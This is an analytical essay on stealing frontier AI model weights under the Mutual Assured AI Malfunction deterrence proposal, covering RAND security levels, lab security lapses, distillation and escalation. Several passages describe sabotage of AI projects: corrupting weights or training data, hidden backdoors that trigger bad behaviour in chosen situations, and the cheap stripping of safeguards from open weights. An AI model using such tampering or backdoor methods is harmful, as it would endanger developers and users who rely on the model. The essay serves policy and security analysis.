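# Model theft under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: whether stealing a frontier AI provokes, replaces or strengthens threats of sabotage

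## The 2025 proposal: sabotage threats, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a condition in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any of its AI projects that threaten their survival. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no major power would let a rival reach it first and alone, and that the prospect of sabotage could therefore keep all of them from trying.

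A state that fears a rival's AI can also steal it. Theft might provoke sabotage, make it unnecessary, or make threats of sabotage more credible. Which of these to expect depends a good deal on how the 2025 proposal works. Scholars are still debating the proposal, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) cites it alongside several of its critics.

### What a thief gets

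Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer spends heavily on chips, electricity and staff to produce them, and they are stored as a file. Model theft means copying that file without permission. The owner normally keeps the original, so after a theft two states have the model instead of one.

A stolen copy of a model is useful only with chips to run it on. AI chips cost $30,000 or more apiece, Hendrycks told the AI law fellow Kevin Frazier on a podcast (*Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja 2025). The number of chips limits how many copies of a model can work at once, and much of the alarm behind the proposal is about how many copies that could be. Hendrycks gave the example of a company with some 200 human researchers that develops an AI good at AI research and could then run 100,000 copies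 of it around the clock, each at 100 times human speed. A thief with a hundredth of the chips would have the same weights but get very roughly a hundredth of that workforce.

A few copies are enough for other purposes. A terrorist group that wanted expert help with a virus might need only one running copy. A thief with spare chips can also alter the model, for instance by training it further.

### Why rivals would sabotage

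The argument for MAIM, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents it, starts from the premise that if a state builds superintelligence, its rivals have reason to fear the outcome whether that state keeps control of it or loses control.

If the leading state keeps control of its AI, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect it to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. They make this argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay answering critics of the proposal. In the podcast, Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines and a missile defence good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. Either would weaken a rival's ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. At the extreme, the leading state would have a strategic monopoly, dominance so complete that other states' nuclear weapons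 no longer protect them. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure rivals. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the AI was for peaceful use.

If the state loses control, everyone is in danger, including its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja think loss of control is most likely during an *intelligence recursion*, which *Superintelligence Strategy* defines as AI research that runs entirely without humans, whereas today AI only assists. In a recursion, AIs design their successors with very little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider it the most plausible route to dominance, because research at machine speed could turn a small lead into a large one. The proposal therefore treats it as the main example of an activity to deter, though critics dispute whether it is a usable red line.

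Two critics of the proposal, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that any state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough if the leader starts a recursion in that time. Their evidence is mostly that the heads of AI companies plan for one, which is better evidence of what the companies intend than of what is possible. Still, the proposal only needs governments to find the prospect plausible enough to act on, since proof may come too late for them to respond.

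In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described AI projects as badly exposed to sabotage. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja also call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax". In March, Hendrycks had described American AI as basically an open book to China. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only slowly, and it would lose ground to competitors in the process.

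Rivals with both the motive and the means will sabotage a state's bid for dominance, or at least threaten to. A state that expects this has less reason to make the bid. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the threat alone could be enough to deter it.

Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis question whether governments have the foresight to take aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt it. That seems right about preparation, but ordering an attack on another great power's leading companies is a political decision. Hendrycks himself told Frazier that he expected decision makers to think this way only later, once more of them believed that very powerful AI was close.

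### Denial, punishment and the nuclear comparison

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a car owner who installs a camera or an anti-theft device, or leaves nothing valuable on the seat, so that thieves try an easier target. Punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds. As an example, Hendrycks told Frazier that China could probably take down an American power grid but holds off because the United States would likely do the same to China. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observes that states have in practice leaned towards punishment.

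Denial is the harder of the two to prove effective. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly faults a book on the subject because its chapters describe Israeli and Japanese missile defences without showing that any enemy gave up an attack because of them. Any claim that MAIM is working will face the same difficulty, since a state that holds back from pursuing superintelligence may do so for unrelated reasons.

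MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. The attacker wrecks or delays the project so that the bid for dominance fails. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues argue that a state therefore has little to lose by trying, since it loses the project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful against a state determined to race. If rivals tie the worst sabotage to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, that state has reason to choose safer ones. It must also spend on protection what it could have spent on research, and if it continues despite warnings, it reveals its intentions.

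This is a fair answer, but it claims less than the original proposal, which was meant to prevent a race, not just make it slower and more careful. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would press on at all costs against the response they describe, but that response includes escalation beyond the first acts of sabotage. To deter a state willing to risk losing its project, the threat probably needs to include some punishment.

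The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which no state strikes first because each expects a devastating strike in return. Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely for the allusion. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to disrupt a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for many decades, but they want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to arrangements that they can verify.

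Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who had objected that retaliation under MAIM would be unreliable and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage that comes first is not retaliation, and that the risk of it can deter whether or not anyone can trace it, a conclusion that matters for covert acts of every kind. Their argument is strong when the aim is simply to stop a project, but weaker when they want early, mild sabotage to signal that a state has crossed a line. A developer whose training run fails for no visible reason may not realise that the failure was a message, let alone who sent it.

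### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on, or at least make known, an *escalation ladder*: a ranking of hostile acts from mild to severe, so that each act signals what may come next. The example in their paper climbs through these stages:

1. espionage against the rival's AI project;
2. covert sabotage;
3. overt cyberattacks;
4. kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes, on data centres.

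The wider military escalation that such attacks would threaten lies above these stages, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out in its restatement of the proposal. Theft of weights does not fit neatly into either of the two lowest stages. Like a spy, a thief copies information and normally leaves the original intact, but the thief also obtains a working model.

Hendrycks emphasizes the middle of the escalation ladder. He told Frazier that a state can stop a data centre by disabling the power plant beside it, and he thought kinetic strikes "pretty needless". He would like states to build AI data centres away from cities so that even the milder attacks don't hurt bystanders. He takes this idea from nuclear planners who at one stage preferred to target military bases over cities.

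The middle of the ladder may not stay available. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that better AI-driven surveillance makes covert sabotage infeasible and that developers learn to resist cyberattacks. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja also see this danger, so they advise states against hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals would take it as a drastic escalation.

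Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that they are describing a situation and not calling for attacks. Their paper holds that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Hendrycks was more careful in the podcast, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that China was not talking in these terms. But the proposal also gives advice. In the podcast he recommended that the United States get better at spying on foreign AI programmes and develop cyberattacks against data centres and their power plants, so that its threats would be credible. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy site carries a statement that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". The fairest reading is that the three recommend the threat in the hope of never carrying it out, as nuclear planners did for decades, but their proposal still asks governments to prepare the attacks.

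### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

The first of the proposal's three parts, sabotage threats, deals with superpowers' destabilizing AI projects. The other two, nonproliferation and competitiveness, address different dangers.

Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors, chiefly terrorist groups and small pariah states. Deterrence works on actors who want to survive. Hendrycks uses "rogue" for those who may not want to, or who are not prudent enough to act on that wish, so threats may not stop them. The capabilities of most concern are expert help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under the measures the Center for AI Safety lists, governments would track high-end chips and stop smuggling, while developers would guard model weights against leaks and build safeguards to detect and block malicious use. Hendrycks points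 to precedents in the controls on dangerous pathogens, chemicals and nuclear material.

Hendrycks also thinks the superpowers could cooperate on nonproliferation while deterring each other elsewhere, because neither gains from a terrorist with a bioweapon. Frazier asked whether China might let some advanced AI reach armed groups in the Middle East to draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks thought this would be imprudent, since a single model combines many dangerous capabilities and a state could hardly pass on some without the rest. That gives China a reason to be cautious but offers little assurance that it would be. The same concern applies to theft, because a superpower that steals a model becomes one more holder from whom a rogue actor might get it.

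The competitiveness part of the proposal is meant to keep a state from growing weak while it attends to sabotage threats and nonproliferation. Its measures include bringing AI into the armed forces, writing laws for AI agents and softening economic disruption that could unsettle a country's politics. The most pressing measure is to manufacture more chips at home. Hendrycks estimated in March 2025 that Western-allied countries accounted for over 90 per cent of the value added in the AI chip supply chain, but that the chain ended in Taiwan. An invasion or blockade of the island would wipe out America's main advantage, and he cited forecasters who put the chance of an invasion within the decade at 20 per cent or more.

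Hendrycks also hopes that states will compete mainly in robotics, chips and drones, where a lead does not threaten anyone's survival. They would still compete in AI short of superintelligence, which limits how tightly they can secure their models. He doubts that an American lab could keep out a superpower's spies without losing much of its workforce.

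## How well the proposal wants model weights protected

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want developers to protect model weights from well-resourced terrorist organisations and from insiders who might release a model because they believe that everyone should have the technology or that AIs should be free. They don't ask developers to keep out the most capable states, a goal they consider implausible.

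They make the same choice when comparing low, medium and high control over AI. For information security, they recommend the medium option, protection against well-financed terrorist groups. The low option is ordinary corporate practice, and the high option is protection against the top-priority programmes of the most capable states. They also prefer that several responsible states, rather than one state or everybody, hold AI models that could serve as weapons. Theft by a superpower is therefore compatible with the world they want, as long as the superpower behaves responsibly and the copy spreads no further.

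Many of the proposed measures are modest. Companies would require multi-factor authentication, give access to the weights only to staff who need it, and close the blinds during internal presentations. Governments would tell companies more about how foreign hackers work and help them vet recruits. States would agree not to release the weights of any AI with the skills of an expert virologist.

### The target on RAND's scale

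The usual scale for such goals comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system could probably stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each would be for attackers of different strength.

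| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Basic access controls, multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
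| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network (except in production use), eight independent layers |

The proposal's target matches SL3 almost word for word, and the option that Hendrycks and his co-authors reject matches SL5. They pass over SL4, which is a problem for their nonproliferation aims. Their rogue actors include small pariah states as well as terrorists, and some pariah states have skilled hackers. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. A developer at SL3 might keep out a terrorist group and still lose its weights to North Korea.

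### What the laboratories have reached

Leading companies appear to be somewhere near SL3. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, strengthened the protection of its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The "Level 3" in that title refers to Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals last updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" presumably excludes the strongest states. In an earlier copy of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it might at some point become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers.

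*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from 2026, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but it rates a few of Anthropic's controls as closer to SL4. For example, Anthropic lets only approved programs run and limits how much data can leave its network, though it enforces that limit in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The assessment relies heavily on what companies publish about themselves, and recent lapses are a reason to treat it with some caution.

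In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic closed it within a day of finding out, and nobody took any weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own account of its risks, points out that its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters. Weaknesses in contractor access and monitoring matter here because the proposal's security target is largely about insiders.

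### The cost of keeping out a superpower

Hendrycks and his co-authors give three reasons for protecting model weights only against terrorists and insiders. The first is the burden of tighter security. They argue that closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme focus, and that a state that tried would fall behind in AI and lose foreign talent. They say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, though they give no source for this, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

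They are probably right about the time. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that critical measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, or until 2029, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both estimates are roughly right, the most dangerous period will begin before the strongest security is ready. Wildeford and Delaney, who criticize the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubt present security. They think China very likely could steal a current American model if it wanted to.

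Still, "implausible" may be too strong for the longer run. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first version of a standard for the highest level, with productivity as one of its explicit concerns. The same month, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on matching physical security, so this is still far from SL5.

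The argument about talent is weaker than the argument about time, at least for weights. Few researchers need to be able to copy the weights to work with them. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, and RAND thinks restricted interfaces could remove much of the conflict between security and productivity. A company could then keep its foreign researchers and still guard the weights closely. Research ideas are harder to protect this way, because an engineer can remember a model's design and take it elsewhere. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat weights and ideas together as information to protect, but protecting the ideas would account for most of the loss of foreign staff. Some risk to the weights would remain, because foreign staff could still come under pressure to help a thief reach them.

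### Public release and theft by a rival

Their next reason is that public release of dangerous weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and anyone can use them, including terrorists, who are far more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. This ranking seems right, since threats can restrain a superpower.

Theft can lead to release, because the model can then also leak through the thief's staff, contractors and security weaknesses. As an illustration, if each holder of a model has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing it to someone who publishes it, the yearly chance that at least one of two independent holders does so is nearly 10 per cent. If the owner halves its own risk, the total only falls to about 7 per cent, because the owner can't improve the thief's security. The real numbers could be much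 higher or lower. A superpower's intelligence service may well guard a model better than a company does, but the owner won't know whether it does.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer that the thief also wants to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. They point out that the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they hope for similar cooperation with China on AI chips. Cooperating over stolen weights is harder, because a state that denies having stolen a model can hardly ask for help guarding it, whereas Russia did not have to hide that it had uranium. The risk that stolen weights will leak further therefore depends partly on whether the owner knows about the theft and whether the two governments can talk about it.

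This possibility also affects how well the owner should guard its weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on companies' safety claims, supports SL3 for current models because criminals might steal and publish the weights, but adds that real assurance would require SL5. If rogue actors are the main worry, as they are for the proposal's nonproliferation measures, a copy in a rival's hands is one more reason to aim above SL3.

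### AI-assisted hacking

Setting the security target at "well-financed terrorists" also assumes that terrorists are worse hackers than states, a gap that AI may be narrowing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. It also reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. It says the UK AI Security Institute's findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 confirm that autonomous hacking is advancing rapidly.

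Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes real cases in which suspected state-backed groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude for hacking. In one case, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, ran swarms of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations and obtained citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* concludes that AI has removed the advantage in skill that state hackers had over lone criminals. In a separate study, Anthropic found that the share of AI-using attackers it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of a year.

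None of this shows that two students could now steal a frontier model. Anthropic sees only the misuse it catches, and it rates the risks itself. Copying terabytes out of a system designed to prevent copying is also much harder than breaking into a government agency's records, and defenders have AI too. But as attackers improve, a fixed set of security measures protects less. RAND defined its security levels by which attackers each should keep out, then listed measures that should suffice against the attackers of 2024. A developer that wants to keep out terrorists in 2027 may need several of the measures RAND listed for keeping out intelligence agencies.

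Researchers told Fortune (2026) that smaller, cheaper and openly available models may already do much of what Mythos can do in hacking. If the researchers are right, attackers can get better at stealing models without first stealing one, and guarding the best models' weights won't prevent that improvement.

### Fortification as a provocation

The third reason for accepting theft by superpowers is that extreme security might provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine an American project to build superintelligence in a desert compound, which satellites would easily spot and China would see as a bid for dominance. They compare hardened data centres to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because a state that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to strike first. They think even rumours of such hardening could frighten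 a rival.

This argument is persuasive for bunkers, but much less so for ordinary protection of a file. A satellite can't detect that a company has cut the number of people who can copy its weights. Most of the measures RAND lists up to SL4 are similarly hard to see, and a rival would struggle to distinguish them from a company's usual efforts to protect its investment. SL5 is different because it requires isolated networks, heavy guarding and a new approach to building data centres. It would also shut out the spies a rival relies on to judge whether a project is dangerous. A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, lists projects that are "harder to surveil or steal weights from" among the changes that could erode mutual vulnerability. On this view, the possibility of theft helps keep the arrangement stable, so a state shouldn't try to eliminate it entirely.

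That openness also makes tampering easier. Someone who gets far enough into a system to copy the weights may also be able to alter them, although altering a file normally requires more permissions than reading it. The security goal in Anthropic's roadmap covers theft, sabotage and manipulation, and its proposals for legislation (Anthropic 2026) put unauthorised copying and malicious modification of weights in the same class of critical incident. The exposure helps deterrence because a rival can only threaten to sabotage systems it can reach, but an owner that leaves a way in for China's intelligence services cannot be sure that nobody else will find it. A tampered model might also work well most of the time and behave badly only in some situation that the attacker has chosen, rather than simply fail.

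An owner can do something about this without making theft impossible. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether its models' outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether someone had swapped them. By January 2027 it also wants central records of all its critical development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour. Measures like these protect against tampering more than copying. They fit the proposal's security target fairly well, but they would also make covert sabotage harder, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to be able to carry it out.

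### Declared backdoors

One of the proposal's security measures works only after a theft. Companies could declare that they have embedded backdoors in their weights, meaning hidden weaknesses that anyone who knew of them could exploit. A thief that used the model might expose itself to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the declaration could be true or a deliberate deception.

The declaration should not do very much to convince a thief that a backdoor exists, because it is easy to make and a company with no backdoor has just as much reason to make it. But a large model is hard to inspect, and even a modest chance of a hidden weakness might deter a general from connecting a stolen model to weapons or military networks. The thief would at least have to spend time testing the model and retraining it, which might not remove any weakness.

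The effect would be much smaller on a thief with less at stake. A state could run the stolen model on an isolated computer and have people check its work, or use it only to help train its own model. A terrorist group that wants advice on a virus has no military network to expose, although it might worry that the advice was wrong. So a declared backdoor is more useful against superpowers, which the proposal's security target does not try to stop, than against the rogue actors it is meant to stop.

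A real backdoor would also endanger the owner, which runs the same weights. A thief who found it could use it against the owner's systems, and the owner's customers and armed forces would doubt the model just as the thief was meant to. Bluffing about a backdoor avoids the technical danger but still raises those doubts. The idea seems to deserve little more attention than the few sentences Hendrycks and his co-authors give it.

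### The case for hardening

Wildeford and Delaney sketch the opposite course. The United States would harden its AI projects against attack and conceal their progress, so that a rival could not judge where or when to strike. It would also commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than sabotage threats between states that haven't agreed on red lines or an escalation ladder. They also value it for keeping a decisive American victory possible.

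Hardening has several advantages as a response to theft. It is the only approach that tries to keep the weights from everybody, so it addresses further leaks from a thief, tampering and better-armed criminals. It also does not depend on China's restraint or competence in guarding a stolen model. If the measures take years, as RAND thinks, that is a reason to start early.

The plan's weakness is that all three parts have to work together, and theft could defeat it even if nobody ever attacked a data centre. A decisive American victory requires that China not have the same model, and Wildeford and Delaney themselves argue that theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. A threat of massive retaliation might deter a missile strike on a data centre, but few would believe it as a response to copying a file, particularly if the victim could not prove who had copied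 it. Stopping theft would therefore depend on hardening, which would have to reach something like SL5.

The years before it got there would be dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the project during construction. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts that threatening all-out retaliation is a plausible way to escape sabotage but calls it destabilising. Concealment would add to the danger, because a rival that cannot see a project may guess that it is close to success.

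A developer could take a position between these two by aiming for SL4 without bunkers, secrecy about progress or threats of massive retaliation. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends roughly this, as a minimum, for the riskiest models that companies use internally. SL4 would not reliably stop a superpower that made one particular theft a top priority, but it would make routine theft by intelligence agencies much harder and would probably keep out the pariah states that SL3 may let in. This looks like the best of the available options, although nobody can say exactly when better security would begin to alarm a rival.

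Companies are unlikely to go very far alone in securing their weights, since security slows them down and their competitors may not follow. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 unilaterally, partly because less careful companies would then rush it. Another RAND report sets out ways to spread the burden, including government-enforced standards, a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, and an industry body that certifies companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign in 2026 that the American government would compel companies to act.

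## Whether theft counts as sabotage and whether it would provoke it

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that puts "model weights stolen" on the covert sabotage rung, beside attacks that degrade training runs or make chips fail more often. The espionage rung below it covers spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and buildings. They don't explain why they class theft as sabotage. Copying a model's weights leaves the original running, so theft looks like espionage, which states practise constantly and seldom answer with force.

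In a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal argues that a state is in danger when a rival's AI is far better than its own, however good either is. Stealing weights narrows that gap, so the defender calls it "arguably a type of maiming attack", the proposal's term for an attack on a rival's AI project.

Theft resembles sabotage in that it can take away the large lead that would let one state dominate the others. But it does this by helping the follower catch up, without slowing the leader. A state can also catch up by hiring better researchers, buying more chips or reading published papers, and nobody would call those attacks.

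The difference may not matter much to a state that fears domination, but it matters a great deal to one that fears loss of control. If the owner is about to start an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their successors without humans, stealing its current model does not stop the recursion, and afterwards two states may be able to attempt one. Theft can therefore replace sabotage only against domination, one of the two dangers MAIM is meant to prevent.

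The ladder makes more sense as a ranking of how seriously a victim would take each act. Theft can rank above ordinary spying without being sabotage, because losing a frontier model is worse than losing some emails.

### Four cases

In the simplest case, a thief copies the weights and touches nothing else. The owner's project doesn't malfunction, and the owner may never learn of the theft. The owner loses its lead only temporarily, because it keeps its researchers, its chips and the next model in training. If the thief then makes progress half as fast as the owner, after a year it is again six months of the owner's work behind. To stay level, it must steal again or learn the owner's methods as well. Such a theft is espionage that helps the thief catch up, and calling it sabotage would only add a reason to retaliate.

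A state that copies a rival's model weights and then tampers with the original has clearly committed sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues give tampering with weights and training data as examples of covert sabotage. Copying gives the thief a good model and tampering makes the owner's model worse, so the thief could end up ahead.

These two cases look alike to the owner at first, because a security team that discovers someone has copied the model doesn't yet know whether the intruder also changed something. The team has to compare the model with a trusted backup, and perhaps check the training data too, before anyone can rely on either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to recognize. An owner that has just found an intruder may also blame the intruder for a run that did poorly for ordinary reasons.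 This is probably the best argument for putting theft and sabotage on the same rung, though it rests on what victims will suspect rather than on what thieves have done.

Imitation through a model's public interface is much further from sabotage. In this method, called distillation, a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company never obtains the weights, but its model comes to resemble the original in the skills it asked about. Developers routinely use distillation on their own models. The main official account of its use against American companies is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from America's signals intelligence agency, cybersecurity agency and federal police. The imitators pay for access. According to the advisory,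 Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

An act must do more than narrow the gap to count as a maiming attack, because distillation and a good deal of ordinary business conduct narrow it too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, which is a commercial dispute between two American companies. When a Chinese company does the same thing on a larger scale, the effect on the balance between states may be serious, perhaps more serious than that of a single theft of weights, but the act is still mostly a breach of contract.

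Imitation is also limited to models that a developer has put on the market. This matters for the proposal because a developer's best model, used privately to speed up its own research, is the kind that could begin a recursion. A rival can't query such a model, so it would have to steal the weights to get it.

An insider who publishes the weights is the oddest of the four cases. The owner's model still works, but the gap closes for every state at once, even those that did nothing. Judged by how far it closes the gap, this would be the largest maiming attack possible, yet there may be no rival state behind it. The owner also loses control over how the model is used. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that anyone can run such a model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they do with it, and can remove its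 safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), writing about a Chinese model that its developer released deliberately, puts the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Threats of sabotage are useless against such an insider, who has no AI project to lose. If the insider worked secretly for a foreign government, the owner could threaten that government, but would first have to establish the connection, and by then could not get the weights back.

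### What would trigger sabotage of the thief

Sabotage under MAIM is preventive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it whenever any rival believes that a project poses an unacceptable risk. Under the proposal, then, a theft gives states a reason for sabotage only if it creates a destabilizing project. The owner of the stolen AI might still retaliate out of anger or to deter further theft. The proposal neither requires nor rules out such retaliation, and a state could separately declare theft a red line.

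Often the thief will only catch up, with a model as good as the owner's and no more chips to run it on. The owner has lost an expensive advantage but doesn't face domination. If the owner sabotaged the thief just to recover its lead, it would be defending the sort of advantage that the proposal expects other states to find threatening. The thief has less reason to sabotage the owner while its copy is up to date.

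A successful theft may even make a weaker state less likely to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Third states would probably not intervene either. If China stole an American model, Russia would be behind two countries instead of one, but neither could dictate terms to everyone else.

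A thief with more chips than the owner could run more copies of the same model, try more ideas and soon be ahead. The owner would then have the motive for sabotage that its rival had before the theft. Third states would share that motive if they thought the thief's lead could become decisive.

This describes an American theft from China better than a Chinese theft from America. The United States has more access to advanced chips and has tried to keep China from getting them, so stealing a Chinese breakthrough could put it well ahead. But American chips are divided among competing companies, so a government that concentrated its chips on one stolen model might match the company it stole from, even if its country had far fewer chips than the United States.

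If the thief starts a recursion, nearly everyone has a reason to act. The owner and third states would fear both the thief's dominance and a loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the risk of losing control to alarm even the allies of a state that attempted a recursion.

Theft could make a recursion more likely, because it might give a state a model capable of automating research years before the state could have built one. The copy also loses value as the owner trains better models, so the thief has an incentive to use it quickly. And the thief doesn't have the people who trained the model and know its faults, which makes it riskier to let the model run a research programme.

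The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney expects a recursion to take months and thinks that rivals could detect and disrupt it. If so, an owner that discovers a theft can wait to see what the thief does with the model before striking. But an owner that doubts it can see inside the thief's data centres may not want to wait. The owner might also be the one closer to a recursion, particularly if it trained the stolen model to do AI research. In that case the thief has the stronger reason for sabotage.

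The remaining possibility is that the copy reaches a rogue actor. The owner, the thief and almost every other government would want to stop a terrorist group from using it. Sabotaging the thief's project would come too late to help. An earlier threat of sabotage might have made the thief guard its copy, but only if the owner had known about the theft and said so. The terrorists themselves may have no project worth sabotaging, since one copy on a modest number of chips could be enough for their purposes. States would have to rely on police work, intelligence and ordinary defences. A small pariah state with a data centre is a more conventional target, and one of the few against which the owner and the thief might act together.

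An attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Nobody had to steal either one, and sabotaging a Chinese data centre afterwards would not have stopped the attacker from using them.

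### Chips, power and staff as targets

Theft also changes what a saboteur can usefully attack. Destroying a rival's centrifuges, as Stuxnet did in Iran, sets its nuclear programme back by the time it takes to replace them. But a thief can keep copies of a stolen model in several places, including on drives that aren't connected to any network, so finding and deleting one copy achieves very little.

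Some of the proposed sabotage methods are also much less effective against a thief. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning data, corrupting weights and interfering with the calculations that adjust a model during training. These attacks work best on an unfinished model. A thief already has a finished one, tested at the owner's expense, and is vulnerable to these attacks only when it trains the model further or uses it to build a successor.

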